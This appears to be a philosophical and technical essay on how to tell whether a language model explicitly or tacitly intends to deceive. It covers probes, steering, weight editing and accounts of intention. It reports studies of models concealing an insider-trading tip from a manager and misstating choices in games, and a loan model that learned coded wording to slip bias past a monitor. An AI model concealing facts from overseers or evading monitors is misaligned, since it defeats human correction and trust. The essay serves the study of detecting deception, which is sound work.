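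Suppose a network is answering the boss's question about the tip. One of its activations, *t*, is 1 if the network received a tip and 0 if it didn't. Another, *s*, is 1 if the network is about to say "yes" and 0 if it is about to say "no". The answer is false when *t* and *s* differ, because the network then either denies a real tip or claims one it never received. Suppose also that all four combinations of *t* and *s* are equally likely.

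A linear probe flags the answer as false if *w*₁*t* + *w*₂*s* + *b* is greater than zero. To be right in every case, it would have to satisfy four conditions:

- No tip, says "no" (true): *b* ≤ 0
- Tip, says "no" (false): *w*₁ + *b* > 0
- No tip, says "yes" (false): *w*₂ + *b* > 0
- Tip, says "yes" (true): *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* ≤ 0

Adding the conditions for the two false answers gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0. Adding the conditions for the two true answers gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so a linear rule can get at most three of the four cases right, an accuracy of 75 per cent. The rule *t* + *s* − 0.5 > 0 achieves this, failing only when the network received a tip and admits it.

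The probe does even worse when measured by usable information. If it turns its score into a probability with the logistic function, its average surprise is lowest when it outputs one half for every input. The linearly usable information is then zero, although *t* and *s* together determine whether the answer is false and so contain one bit of information about it.

One more unit changes this completely. Let the unit compute *t* + *s* − 1 and turn negative results into zero, so that it outputs 1 only when *t* and *s* are both on. A linear rule that also has access to this output can subtract it twice from *t* + *s*:

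| Tip received (*t*) | About to say "yes" (*s*) | Output of the extra unit | *t* + *s* − 2 × extra unit | Is the answer false? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |

A linear probe on the next layer can therefore be right every time, even though the network has received no new information about the tip or the answer since the earlier layer. A researcher who probed only the earlier layer might wrongly conclude that the network had no information about whether its answer was false.

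The choice of examples can produce the opposite mistake. Suppose the data include no case in which the network falsely claims to have received a tip. A rule that flags the answer whenever *t* − *s* is greater than 0.5 will then score 100 per cent, and a linear probe will seem able to decode falsehood at the earlier layer, even though the same rule would miss every invented tip.

### What the network extracts and what it uses

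A more powerful probe could read falsehood from the earlier layer by carrying out the extra step itself. Its success would be hard to interpret, since the network might never carry out that step. In the extreme case, someone could attach a probe as large as a language model to the network's earliest layer, where the activations do little more than encode the words of the prompt. The probe might detect that the prompt describes a situation in which lying would be advantageous. A person could infer the same from reading the prompt, and neither success would be evidence that the network had made that inference.

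Larger probes also need more data. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of estimating V-information from a sample, and the bound gets looser as the rules in V get more complex. It typically shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes about four times as many.

How easily the network can extract information also depends on which layer the information is in. If extracting it takes three layers of processing, a network with forty layers can do this from layer 5 but not from layer 39 within the same forward pass. A different network, whose later weights respond to other patterns, might extract nothing from an identical vector. Explicitness is therefore relative to the rest of the network, just as Kirsh makes it relative to the creature.

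Even information that the network could extract in one step may have no effect on what it does. Suppose one activation records whether the tip arrived on a Monday, and every later unit gives it a weight of zero. A linear probe can decode this information, but changing the activation would never change the answer. A layer with thousands of units may also happen to contain something like the extra unit in the table. A probe could then detect false answers even though the network doesn't use the information that they are false.

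Ease of extraction can't rule out such cases, because a system may not use information that it could easily use. In Steiner's summary, Kirsh had a further condition that comes closer to requiring use. It ties what a symbol explicitly encodes to the processes it sets off in constant time.

### Control tasks

Researchers can use control tasks to estimate how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced the method in 2019 for probes that predict grammatical properties of words. The researcher keeps the activations and the type of probe but replaces the real labels with arbitrary ones. For instance, the researcher might assign each word in the vocabulary a random class, so that "bridge" always belongs to class 3. Nothing in the network's training would lead it to represent these classes, so a probe that predicts them in new sentences must have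 learned during its own training which word goes with which class.

A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the arbitrary ones. Suppose a large nonlinear probe scores 92 per cent on the real labels and 90 per cent on the arbitrary ones, while a linear probe scores 88 and 55 per cent. The large probe is slightly more accurate on the real labels, but the linear probe's result is much better evidence about the network because its selectivity is 33 points rather than 2.

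A control task for deception could assign a random colour to each scenario in a data set. The researcher would train a probe to predict the colours from some of the replies in each scenario and test it on the rest. If the probe did well, it would have learned to recognise the scenarios. A deception probe trained and tested on the same split might then have learned only which scenarios contained lies.

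Control tasks can't show that the network uses what a probe finds. For example, a linear probe for the Monday activation could have excellent selectivity even if the network didn't use that activation. Control tasks also can't separate real properties that tend to occur together, such as the falsehood of a statement and the intention to deceive someone with it.

### Steering and ablation

To find out whether a network uses a pattern, researchers change the pattern during a forward pass and compare the outputs. In steering, they add a multiple of a chosen direction *v* to the activations, replacing *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength of the change. In ablation, they remove the part of the activations that lies along *v*. If *v* has length 1, ablation replaces *h* with *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*. For example, if *h* = (2, 1) and *v* = (0.6, 0.8), then *h* · *v* is 2, so ablation subtracts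 (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with *v* is zero.

If ablating a direction changes nothing, the network may not use that direction, it may hold the same information elsewhere, or later layers may compensate. A change in the output isn't conclusive either, because strong steering can push activations to values that no ordinary text would produce, and the network's behaviour at those values is poor evidence about how it normally works.

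As a precaution, researchers can check that random directions of the same length don't have the same effect. They can also record the component along *v* on a matching prompt, such as one with no tip, and insert that value into the run with the tip. This keeps the component within its usual range, although its combination with the other activations may still be unusual.

Suppose that steering along some direction makes the trading model deny the tip, and ablating that direction makes it admit the tip. The network can evidently use the direction, but it's still unclear what the direction represents. It might represent the aim of keeping the boss from finding out, the answer "no", or false statements in general.

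Researchers can separate these possibilities by changing the situation. If the boss asks "Did you rely only on public information?", the lie is "yes". Steering along a direction for "no" would make the model more honest, while steering along a direction for concealment should make it say "yes". Researchers could also test a case where the model has learned that this boss always believes the opposite of what it tells him. Steering along a direction for false statements would still make the model deny the tip, and the boss would conclude that there had been one. A model trying to keep him from finding out would do better to admit the tip.

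### When an activation state is explicit

Taken together, these tests suggest a standard for saying that an activation state explicitly represents some content:

1. **The content is cheap to decode.** A reader no more powerful than the later parts of the network can extract it from the state.
2. **The network uses the state.** Changing the state, within its normal range, changes what the network goes on to do.
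3. **The network uses the state as having that content.** When researchers change the state in situations where the possible contents come apart, the effects are the ones that this content would explain.

High accuracy on new examples is evidence only for the first condition, and whether it supports even that condition depends on the kind of probe. The third condition is the hardest to establish, because researchers can exclude only the alternatives they have thought of and tested. For a deceptive intention, the alternatives include the falsehood of the statement, the topic of the conversation and an instruction to play a role.

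A network could also meet the standard for the tip and for the boss's beliefs without meeting it for the aim of misleading him.

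## When a disposition in the weights counts as tacit knowledge

If no activation state represents the aim of misleading the boss, someone might still say that the network has the aim tacitly. This claim is empty unless something could show it to be false. Every regular behaviour fits some rule, so if fitting a rule were enough for tacit knowledge, rubber bands would tacitly know that they should stretch when pulled. The philosopher Martin Davies proposed a stricter account in 1987 and 1990, building on Gareth Evans's work on how speakers know what sentences mean. On his account, roughly, a system tacitly knows a rule if a single causal structure inside it explains all the behaviour the rule covers.

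### A language with a hundred sentences

Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates, which together make a hundred sentences. The name *a* refers to John and *b* to Harry, while the predicate *F* means "is bald" and *G* means "is happy". So *Fa* means that John is bald, and *Gb* means that Harry is happy.

Suppose Anna has memorised the meaning of each of the hundred sentences separately, while Ben has learned the twenty words and combines their meanings. Both give the right meaning for every sentence, so nobody can tell them apart by testing them on the language. Their answers fit both a theory with a hundred separate entries and one with twenty entries and a rule for combining them.

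W. V. Quine had raised this problem against Noam Chomsky, who explained people's speech by rules of grammar that they follow but often can't state. Quine asked how one particular set of rules could guide a speaker if many sets fit what she says and she represents none of them explicitly. Davies answers by looking at causes. When several transitions from input to output share a pattern, he asks whether some mechanism "operates as a causal common factor to mediate those several transitions". Ben has such a mechanism for the ten sentences about John, and Anna doesn't.

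If Ben already knows how names and predicates combine, he can learn all hundred meanings from ten examples, as long as each word appears in one of them, whereas Anna has to hear all hundred.

It also shows up in the effects of damage. If Ben loses whatever connects *a* with John, he fails on the ten sentences containing *a* but still understands the other ninety. Those ninety matter because knocking Ben unconscious would also stop him understanding all ten sentences about John, but we would learn nothing about how he understands them. Anna, by contrast, could forget *Fa* and still remember *Ga*.

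Revision is a better test of tacit knowledge than damage is, because Anna's brain might happen to store her ten sentences about John next to each other, so that one small injury removed them all. If a surgeon altered Ben's mechanism so that it connected *a* with Mary, Ben would take *Fa* to mean that Mary is bald, *Ga* to mean that Mary is happy, and so on for all ten sentences. The surgeon would have to make ten separate alterations to get the same result in Anna.

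Having a lookup table doesn't by itself make someone a memoriser like Anna. Ben might look up his twenty words in a kind of mental table, but each of his entries serves ten sentences, and his way of combining a name with a predicate needn't have an entry.

In *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), Millière and Buckner describe a similar, ongoing dispute over whether language models' performance comes from humanlike capacities or from shallow pattern matching. Davies's account makes part of this dispute testable, since researchers can alter a model's components much more easily than a surgeon can alter Ben's.

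### Davies's conditions and neural networks

*Explanations in AI as Claims of Tacit Knowledge* (Lam, 2022) proposes that people who try to explain AI systems should look for tacit knowledge. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025, *Philosophy of Science*) argues that some language models have it, and sets out three conditions for tacit knowledge from Davies.

The first condition, semantic description, requires the system's inputs and outputs to represent or register something. The second, causal systematicity, requires a common causal factor that corresponds to a pattern in what the inputs and outputs mean. The third, syntactic structure (in a sense unrelated to grammar), requires inputs of the same type to share some physical property that leads the system to process them through that factor.

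The rubber band is excluded because it fails the requirement of semantic description. It has a common causal factor, since the same tangle of long molecules explains every stretch, but a pull doesn't mean anything. Anna's phrase book has meaningful inputs and outputs but fails the requirement of causal systematicity. The exclusion of rubber bands is not entirely clear-cut, however, because neither Davies nor Budding says in detail what it takes for a state to represent something. If someone hung the band from a hook beside a scale in grams, its length would indicate weight, and it would be harder to say why the band didn't tacitly know how length depends on weight.

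Davies thought that neural networks with distributed representations, where each content is spread over many units, fail the condition of syntactic structure. In such a network the pattern for "coffee" differs between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two patterns may share no property that would send both phrases through the same mechanism. *Knowledge of Rules, Causal Systematicity, and the Language of Thought* (1998) objects that this puts distributed networks in the same class as lookup tables, which seems wrong. The article proposes a modified version of causal systematicity and connects it with the idea that one physical structure can underlie several dispositions. For example, the free electrons in copper make it conduct both heat and electricity. Likewise, a single set of weights could produce a network's answers about many subjects.

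Budding keeps the requirement of causal systematicity but weakens the requirement of syntactic structure. She requires only that a network place inputs with similar meanings close together in its vector space, so that it processes them similarly. She attributes this to the embedding layer, the first stage of a transformer, which turns each token into a vector.

Her reply to Davies could be stronger for single words, but it is weaker for whole sentences. In a standard transformer, the embedding layer gives a token the same vector wherever it occurs, except for position information that some designs add. The two phrases about coffee therefore share a property at the start, and later layers add the context. But two sentences can have the same meaning with no words in common, and the later layers are needed to give them similar representations. Similarity between representations can also mislead,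 since "the tip was public" and "the tip was not public" share almost all their words but have opposite meanings.

### What editing a stored fact shows

Budding's main evidence for causal systematicity comes from experiments that Kevin Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They wanted to know where a model stores facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. They corrupted the model's activations until it no longer completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", then restored the original activations piece by piece to see which ones brought the answer back. The multilayer perceptrons in the middle layers were especially important. A multilayer perceptron is the part of a layer that processes each token's vector separately, after attention has brought in information from earlier tokens.

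Meng and colleagues suggested that these parts work as stores of keys and values. The vector for "Eiffel Tower" acts as a key, and the weights turn it into a value, another vector that represents properties of the tower such as its location. If so, it should be possible to change the fact by changing the weights. In the simplest version of such an edit, a matrix of weights *W* turns a key *k* into the value *Wk*. To make the tower's key *k*\* produce a new value *v*\*, one replaces *W* with

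*W*′ = *W* + (*v*\* − *Wk*\*) *k*\*ᵀ / (*k*\* · *k*\*),

where *k*\*ᵀ is the key written as a row. The output for any other key *k* then changes by

(*v*\* − *Wk*\*) × (*k* · *k*\*) / (*k*\* · *k*\*).

Suppose *k*\* is (1, 0). A paraphrase that reaches the layer as (0.9, 0.3) gets 90 per cent of the change. An unrelated subject gets none of it if it arrives as (0, 1), but 20 per cent if it arrives as (0.2, 1), so the edit can affect subjects it wasn't meant to change. Meng and colleagues' own formula also adjusts for the keys that the layer usually receives, to disturb other facts less.

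They measured both kinds of effect. Generalisation is how often the edit also changes the answers to paraphrases, like Ben's ten sentences about John, and specificity is how often it leaves unrelated answers alone, like his ninety others. Both scores were fairly high. Budding describes an edit that changed the tower's location in the model to Berlin. The model then described people passing the Brandenburg Gate on their way to the tower. She concludes that the edited component works as a kind of causal common factor, and calls the evidence for tacit knowledge compelling but preliminary.

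She gives several reasons for caution. Neither score was perfect, possibly because the same units take part in many processes. The model she discusses, GPT-J, is an early one. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits in other places worked about as well as edits where the tracing method had located the fact. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) likewise reports that changing one part of a model can alter its knowledge of a concept even when there is strong evidence that the concept is stored elsewhere.

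Hase's result weakens the claim about storage more than the claim about a common factor. If an edit for one sentence also changes the answers to its paraphrases, the model's states at the edited layer must be similar for the sentence and its paraphrases. This is evidence that the model processes them through a shared route. It isn't evidence that the old fact was stored at that layer, because the edit might override a fact stored elsewhere.

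Every test of this kind also depends on how researchers divide the network into components. *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that researchers must make this choice before any causal analysis and can't derive it from the analysis. Suppose eight layers each contribute part of a fact. A researcher may find no common factor when treating each layer as a separate component, but find one when grouping the eight together. The post recommends that researchers share both their mathematics and how they chose their variables. They can also fix the division in advance and test it on sentences they didn't use to choose it.

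Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue more broadly that methods for looking inside models are too fragile to settle whether models have states like beliefs or intentions, and that interpretability should start from behaviour. Editing experiments do rely on behaviour, since researchers judge each edit by the model's answers. But ordinary behaviour can't distinguish Anna from Ben, so finding out whether a disposition has a common cause requires intervention. In her November 2025 dissertation, *What do language models know when they know language?*, Budding bases criteria for such interventions on James Woodward's theory of causal explanation. She applies them to two methods and finds preliminary evidence that at least one identifies tacit knowledge.

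### Three ways for content to be "in the weights"

People who say that a network has something "in its weights" may mean any of three things.

They may mean **stored content**, which the weights turn into an activation state when needed. The location of the Eiffel Tower seems to be an example. If the key–value account is right, the words "Eiffel Tower" cause the network to compute a vector that later layers use as standing for Paris. The location is then tokened, and it is explicit if later layers do use the vector this way. Budding's best evidence therefore concerns content that doesn't stay tacit in Dennett's sense.

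They may instead mean content that shapes processing without ever being tokened. Ben's way of combining names with predicates could be like this, and so could a network's grasp of grammatical agreement. A network that writes "the keys are" and "the key is" may well token whether the subject is singular or plural, but it needn't token the rule that verbs agree with their subjects, even if one mechanism produces the agreement in every sentence.

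Or they may mean **a pattern that only an observer sees**. The theory with twenty entries fits everything Anna says, but nothing in Anna corresponds to its entry for John. Similarly, a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs might fit a rule about pointy ears and a rule about slitted pupils equally well, while its processing follows neither. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) discusses such a view of neural networks, which it traces to Paul Smolensky. On this view, a classical theory of an ability describes an idealised part of a network's behaviour, but the network doesn't embody the theory even tacitly.

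Content is tacit if it shapes processing without being tokened and a common causal factor underlies all the cases. Dennett requires that no state have the content, which excludes stored content once the network has tokened it. The common causal factor is Davies's requirement, and it excludes patterns found only in an observer's description.

Other writers use "tacit" differently. Budding mentions an epistemic sense, in which knowledge is tacit if observers need special tools to identify it. An aim that a model tokened and acted on would then count as tacit merely because people needed a probe to read it. She also mentions a metaphysical sense, which covers only structures that nobody could describe in terms of meaning, even in principle. That would exclude the pocket calculator's adding circuit, which its engineers can describe. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse Where's the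 Intelligence?*, Collins and Thorne (2026) use "tacit knowledge" to mean what experts pick up by talking to each other, such as the judgement that lets physicists ignore a fringe paper on gravitational waves.

The key–value account is compatible with the claim that a network executes its weights and doesn't consult them, even though using a key to get a value sounds like looking something up. Later layers receive the value, "Paris", and can use it in further processing, but they never receive the association between the tower and Paris in a form that further processing could check or reject. The network gets from the tower to Paris by multiplying by the weights.

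For this reason Cummins would not call the association even tacit knowledge. Evans also distinguished tacit knowledge from belief, because people can use a belief for many purposes, while speakers use their tacit grasp of grammar for little besides language. Budding sets this dispute aside and, according to Cursor's *ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?*, an article from her university's news site, acknowledges that tacit knowledge is a limited form of knowledge. Her evidence supports a claim about causal structure, which holds even if Cummins is right that the association should not be called knowledge.

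### One disposition to mislead, or many habits

Suppose a model misleads a boss, a customer, an auditor and a colleague about each of five topics: a tip, a fund's losses, a heater's fault, a missed deadline and a data leak. Its weights might contain one mechanism that produces misleading answers in all twenty situations, or twenty habits that training happened to instil separately.

Researchers could look for a change to the weights that makes the model tell the boss the truth about the tip, then test the changed model in the other nineteen situations. They would also have to test abilities that the change should not affect, such as writing fiction and truthfully answering "no".

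| What becomes honest after the change | What the result suggests |
|---|---|
| Only the answer to the boss about the tip | A separate habit for this situation |
| Answers to the boss on all five topics | A disposition to mislead the boss |
| Answers about the tip to all four people | A disposition to hide the tip |
| All twenty answers, with other abilities intact | A shared disposition to mislead |
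| All twenty answers, but the model can no longer write fiction or answer "no" | Damage to something more general than misleading |

If the researchers found twenty separate habits, "it is disposed to mislead people" would accurately summarise the model's behaviour but would not describe anything the model tacitly represents. Each habit could still be tacit on a smaller scale. For example, one mechanism might produce the denial of the tip however the boss words his question, just as one component may handle every paraphrase about the Eiffel Tower.

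As with ablation, a negative result would be weaker evidence than a positive one, because a second copy of a shared mechanism could still produce the misleading answers. The learning test can partly check for this. If researchers train a model to mislead people about the tip and the heater, and it then also misleads them about the data leak, a shared mechanism is more likely, because separate habits give no reason to expect misleading answers on a topic that the training left out.

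Researchers would again learn more from revising the mechanism than from damaging it. For example, they could use only conversations about the tip to try to revise it so that the model misleads the auditor but is honest with the boss. If the model then does the same on the other four topics, the revision has changed something that all five topics share.

Even if a single mechanism covers all twenty situations, its content might be "say what this person would most like to hear" rather than "cause a false belief". Changing the situation can again distinguish the two. Suppose the boss wants an excuse to close the trading desk and would be delighted to learn of an illegal tip. A model that tells people what they like to hear would admit to the tip, while a model disposed to mislead him would deny it.

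A shared mechanism with the right content would fit both the readable-state hypothesis and the disposition hypothesis. The aim might be stored and become explicit when the boss asks his question. Or the mechanism might turn representations of the tip and of what the boss knows directly into a denial, as Ben turns a name and a predicate into the meaning of a sentence. Disabling the mechanism would make the model honest in both cases, so researchers would have to examine the activations between the mechanism and the answer to tell them apart.

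## Whether a tacit disposition to mislead is an intention to deceive

Suppose researchers have examined the trading model as thoroughly as possible and found one mechanism behind all its misleading answers, but no activation state that represents the aim of making the boss believe there was no tip. Some philosophers would still say the model intends to deceive him, while others would say it only has a habit with the same effects. They disagree partly about what "intention" means and partly about empirical questions, such as what the model would say to a boss who already knew about the tip.

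### The parts of a deceptive intention

Someone who intends to deceive another person about a claim *p* usually believes *p* is false, aims to make the other person believe *p*, expects their own words or actions to achieve this, and has some further goal. In the trading case, *p* is "there was no tip", and the further goal might be keeping the profit. A system could represent some of these parts explicitly and have others only tacitly.

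According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a deceiver must privately keep an accurate representation of the facts while giving false information. The trading model has such a representation when it makes the trade, since it couldn't act on the tip without one. But it may not use that representation when it answers the boss. A model that says "no" to every question about inside information would give the same answer if there had been no tip. A model might also have learned in training that a heater is faulty, and then call it safe without retrieving that fact from its weights. People have beliefs like this too, since very little of what a person believes is on their mind at any one time.

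The expectation is probably the easiest part to leave tacit. Chandler recounts Dretske's example of a hungry rat that has learned to press a lever for food when a red light flashes. The rat has internal states for its hunger and for the light, but none with the content that pressing the lever brings food. Dretske therefore treated that belief as tacit. A model could similarly learn to deny things without representing that people tend to believe denials.

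The goal that the deception serves can also be tacit. One could describe every animal as trying to maximise its genetic fitness, but, as Smith and colleagues point out, we don't expect animals to think about fitness. In experiments on language models, this goal is often explicit because the researchers write it into the prompt.

This leaves the aim that the target believe *p*. A model might answer "no" directly from its representations of the tip, what the boss has heard and the profit, without representing that aim. Whether such a model has a deceptive intention depends on whether the aim can also be tacit.

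### Levels of deception and the changed-belief test

Smith and colleagues adapt a classification of animal deception from a 1986 book edited by Robert Mitchell and Nicholas Thompson. In passive deception, the deceiver is misleading whatever the circumstances. A stick insect, for example, can't help looking like a twig. Conditioned deception responds to circumstances, but only as a reflex or a habit. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, simply because it has learned that whining gets it into the garden.

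In tactical deception, the deceiver acts because of the effect on someone else's mind. A poker player bluffs so that her opponent will think she has a good hand and fold. She wouldn't bluff if she thought he had seen her cards.

The original classification separates innate habits from learned ones. Smith and colleagues combine them because all of a language model's behaviour comes from training, so the distinction has no obvious counterpart there.

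To tell a habit from a tactic, researchers can change what the target believes and see whether the behaviour changes. If the dog keeps whining at a visibly sceptical owner, that suggests a habit. If it stops, it may realise that the owner no longer believes it, or it may have learned that whining doesn't work on people with that expression. The experimenter therefore needs to convey the change of belief in a way the dog hasn't met before, for example by letting the dog see that its owner is watching when it relieves itself a minute before it whines.

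Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, ran a version of this test on two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The prompt cast the model as the trading bot and asked whether it had received non-public information before a merger was announced. In one version, the manager, Amy, knew only what the bot had reported about where the trade came from. In the other, she already knew about the tip. Shkolnikov measured how strongly the model favoured the concealing answer before the software picked a token, because random sampling can produce a false answer that the model ranked below the true one. Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when Amy didn't know about the tip, and Qwen's was 13 points higher.

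What Amy knew therefore affected what the models preferred to say. But these averages combine very different results for the two wordings. With positively worded questions the effect was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen, and with negatively worded ones it was 8 and 1. Someone who wants to hide a tip from Amy has the same reason to hide it however she phrases the question, so an aim to mislead her doesn't explain this pattern well. It is also possible that the models just avoided contradicting what Amy already knew, and had no aim concerning her beliefs when she knew nothing.

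Shkolnikov also tested whether the models were hiding the tip for the sake of returns, by giving the bot the objective of maximising quarterly returns. If they were, this objective should have made them more candid when concealment would forfeit the gains. Instead it made them slightly more inclined to conceal, by 3 points for Gemma and 4 for Qwen. When concealment preserved the gains, the increases were 12 and 9 points. He treats this comparison as exploratory because checks on whether the models had registered the payoffs fell below his standard.

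Researchers can also change what a misleading message could achieve. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, had 18 language models play simple games in which each player chooses A or B. In a competitive game, the model chose and then sent the other player a message about its choice. Eleven models misstated their choice significantly more often when the other player had yet to choose than when that player had already chosen and the message could make no difference. A habit of misstating choices in every situation wouldn't produce this difference.

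Taylor and Bergen still make no claim about intentions. They compare the behaviour to that of birds that feign injury, which natural selection could have produced without the birds intending anything. Passing the changed-belief test doesn't show that the model represents an aim either, since a model that only executes the rule "deny the tip to anyone who hasn't heard about it" would also pass. Tactical deception requires that the model deny the tip *because of* the effect on the boss's mind, and whether it does so depends on what it takes to have an intention.

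### Four accounts of intention

On Fodor's representationalist view, the trading model intends to mislead the boss only if it has a tokened state with that content. Chandler reports that Fodor drew a comparison with water. People used to call many liquids water, and H₂O turned out to be what made them quench thirst. Likewise, Fodor expected cognitive science to show that talk of beliefs and desires explains behaviour because it picks out internal representations. Any other uses of the words would be derivative.

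The best argument for this view starts from a problem that the philosopher Donald Davidson raised. People can have several reasons for doing something and act on only one of them. The trading model might deny the tip to protect the profit, to stay in character, or because "no" is the usual answer to such questions. Each of these would make sense of the denial, so the natural way to identify the real reason is to ask which one caused it. A tokened state is the sort of thing that can cause an answer.

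A mechanism in the weights can also cause an answer. If revising one mechanism changes all the denials, a representationalist needs another reason to say that only a tokened cause counts as an intention to deceive. The most plausible reason is that a tokened aim can combine with whatever else the system learns.

A later confession would be poor evidence of such a state. Shkolnikov told his models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Because every run had the same text up to that point, the activations were also the same, and no run could contain a choice that the others lacked. When he later asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread across all ten. A model that later says it meant to mislead the boss may likewise be producing that explanation only because someone asked.

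Dennett thought that a system has a belief or an aim to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief or aim. Smith and colleagues agree, and hold that an explicit representation might be sufficient for a belief but isn't necessary. Eric Schwitzgebel defends a related account, on which believing something is having roughly the right pattern of dispositions to act, think and feel. If we extend these accounts to intentions, a model that misled the boss flexibly enough would intend to deceive him, whatever its activations contained.

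The way people already attribute intentions supports this view. Juries convict people of fraud without examining their brains. If neuroscientists discovered that no discrete brain state corresponded to the aim of defrauding someone, we would hardly conclude that nobody had ever intended to commit fraud.

Beliefs and aims are hard to infer from behaviour because the same behaviour often fits several combinations of them. Smith and colleagues note that observers can reasonably guess that an animal aims to feed, flee, fight or mate, and can then work out its beliefs. With a language model, both the aims and the beliefs are uncertain.

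A model may also show only part of the pattern. Drayson, in *The fragmented mind*, describes Davidson's view that we can sensibly attribute attitudes only where behaviour is largely rational. Gemma's behaviour fits that condition poorly, because its concealment depended heavily on Amy's knowledge under one wording and only slightly under another. Schwitzgebel allows for in-between cases of belief, and there may be in-between cases of intention too. If so, listing the situations in which the model conceals the tip might be more accurate than answering yes or no to whether it intends to deceive.

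Drayson also distinguishes attributing a mental state to a whole person from attributing content to one of the person's parts. A dispositionalist who says that the trading model intends to deceive is describing the whole model, while a researcher who finds no internal state that represents the aim is describing its parts. Both can be right unless Fodor is right that the whole can have an intention only if some part represents it. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) uses a stricter notion of intention than either the dispositionalist or Fodor. It denies that language models have even implicit communicative intentions, but it does not count processes that are wholly inaccessible to consciousness as implicit intentions.

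Chandler's teleological account defines tacit desire by the function of behaviour. A behaviour may happen to serve many purposes, but its function is the past effect that explains why the behaviour exists now. This gives Chandler an answer to Davidson that doesn't require an internal representation. He leans towards the view that natural selection gives behaviour its function, and for a network the counterpart would be training.

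One problem is that a desire is not yet an intention. The worm-strangling fungus may want a meal in Chandler's sense, but few people would say it intends to have one. The account also makes whether a network has a tacit desire depend entirely on its history. A network that got the same weights by accident would mislead people in the same ways but have no tacit desire to. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) raises a related doubt about Ruth Millikan's theory of language, which also relies on functions. Even if a model's words have meaning because of their function, the theory leaves open whether the model does anything intentionally.

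*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by a counterfactual. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, not watering them would be just as good for her.

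Suppose the trading model gets 10 points of utility if the boss ends up believing there was no tip, and 1 point for answering honestly. Denying the tip gives it 10 and admitting it gives 1. If the boss were going to believe there was no tip whatever the model said, admitting it would give 11. So the model intends the boss's false belief. Suppose the boss's assistant also overhears the denial and believes it. Guaranteeing only the assistant's belief would leave admission at 1 point, so the assistant's false belief is a side effect. Slightly simplified, the formal condition is

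EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with *Y* fixed).

EU is expected utility, π is the policy the agent follows, π′ is an alternative policy, and *Y* is a set of outcomes fixed at the values they would have had under π. To exclude side effects, Ward and colleagues also require that no smaller set would suffice.

In their subjective version, the agent's own model of the world determines the expected utilities. Because those utilities are hard to find out, they add a behavioural version, in which an observer guarantees the outcome and sees whether the system changes what it does. They prove that the versions agree if the system always acts optimally and departs from the alternative only when it strictly gains. The second condition matters for deception. If the trading model got nothing for honesty, denying and admitting would both be worth 10 once the boss's belief was guaranteed. The model might go on denying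 the tip, and the behavioural test would miss an intention that counts under the subjective version.

The test can also give a false positive. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Under the test, this means GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives, but mentioning C-4 in English may instead have made the model recognise what the text was, or give more weight to avoiding harm. Telling the trading model that the boss is already convinced could likewise change more than the intended outcome, for instance by making the scenario look like a test.

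### Three hard cases

Smith and colleagues discuss a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to assess loan applications. It summarised each application, and a second copy of the model made the decision from the summary. The researchers biased the data so that favouring certain nationalities earned more reward, but a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of disfavoured nationalities in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. Given how narrow the training was, Smith and colleagues think it more likely that the model had only acquired a reflex to write critically about some nationalities than that it was planning to fool the monitor.

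In another example, researchers train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. In the remaining case, which is hypothetical, a model hides the tip from people who don't know about it and admits it to people who do. It keeps doing this even when it learns what someone knows in a new way, but researchers can't find a state in it that represents the aim of misleading anyone.

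| Account | Loan model | Alice model | Adaptive model with no state for the aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representationalist | Only if it represents the aim of misleading the monitor | No, unless the name evokes a represented aim of misleading Alice | No |
| Dispositional | Only if it also adapts to other monitors and to what they know | No, because the pattern is too narrow | Yes |
| Teleological | A tacit desire, if training favoured the wording because it misled the monitor | No, if training rewarded wrong answers whatever Alice believed | Depends on what training favoured |
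| Counterfactual, behavioural version | Only if it changes its wording once the monitor is certain to miss the bias | No, if it still gives wrong answers once Alice is certain to have the false belief | Yes, if it becomes honest once the target is certain to have the false belief |

All four accounts lead to the same verdict on the Alice model if it works the way it seems to. Anyone who doubts the verdict should gather more evidence about the model, for example by testing how it responds when told that Alice has already seen the correct answers.

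The accounts can disagree about the loan model even when everyone knows how it works. Suppose it represents no aim and would write the same summaries for any monitor, but training favoured its wording because the monitor missed the bias. Chandler could say that it tacitly desires to mislead the monitor, while Fodor and Dennett could say that it doesn't. All three would still make the same predictions about the model. To reach that point, researchers would first have to establish what training rewarded and whether the model responds to changes in the monitor. They can test both by retraining with a different penalty and by varying what the prompt says about the monitor.

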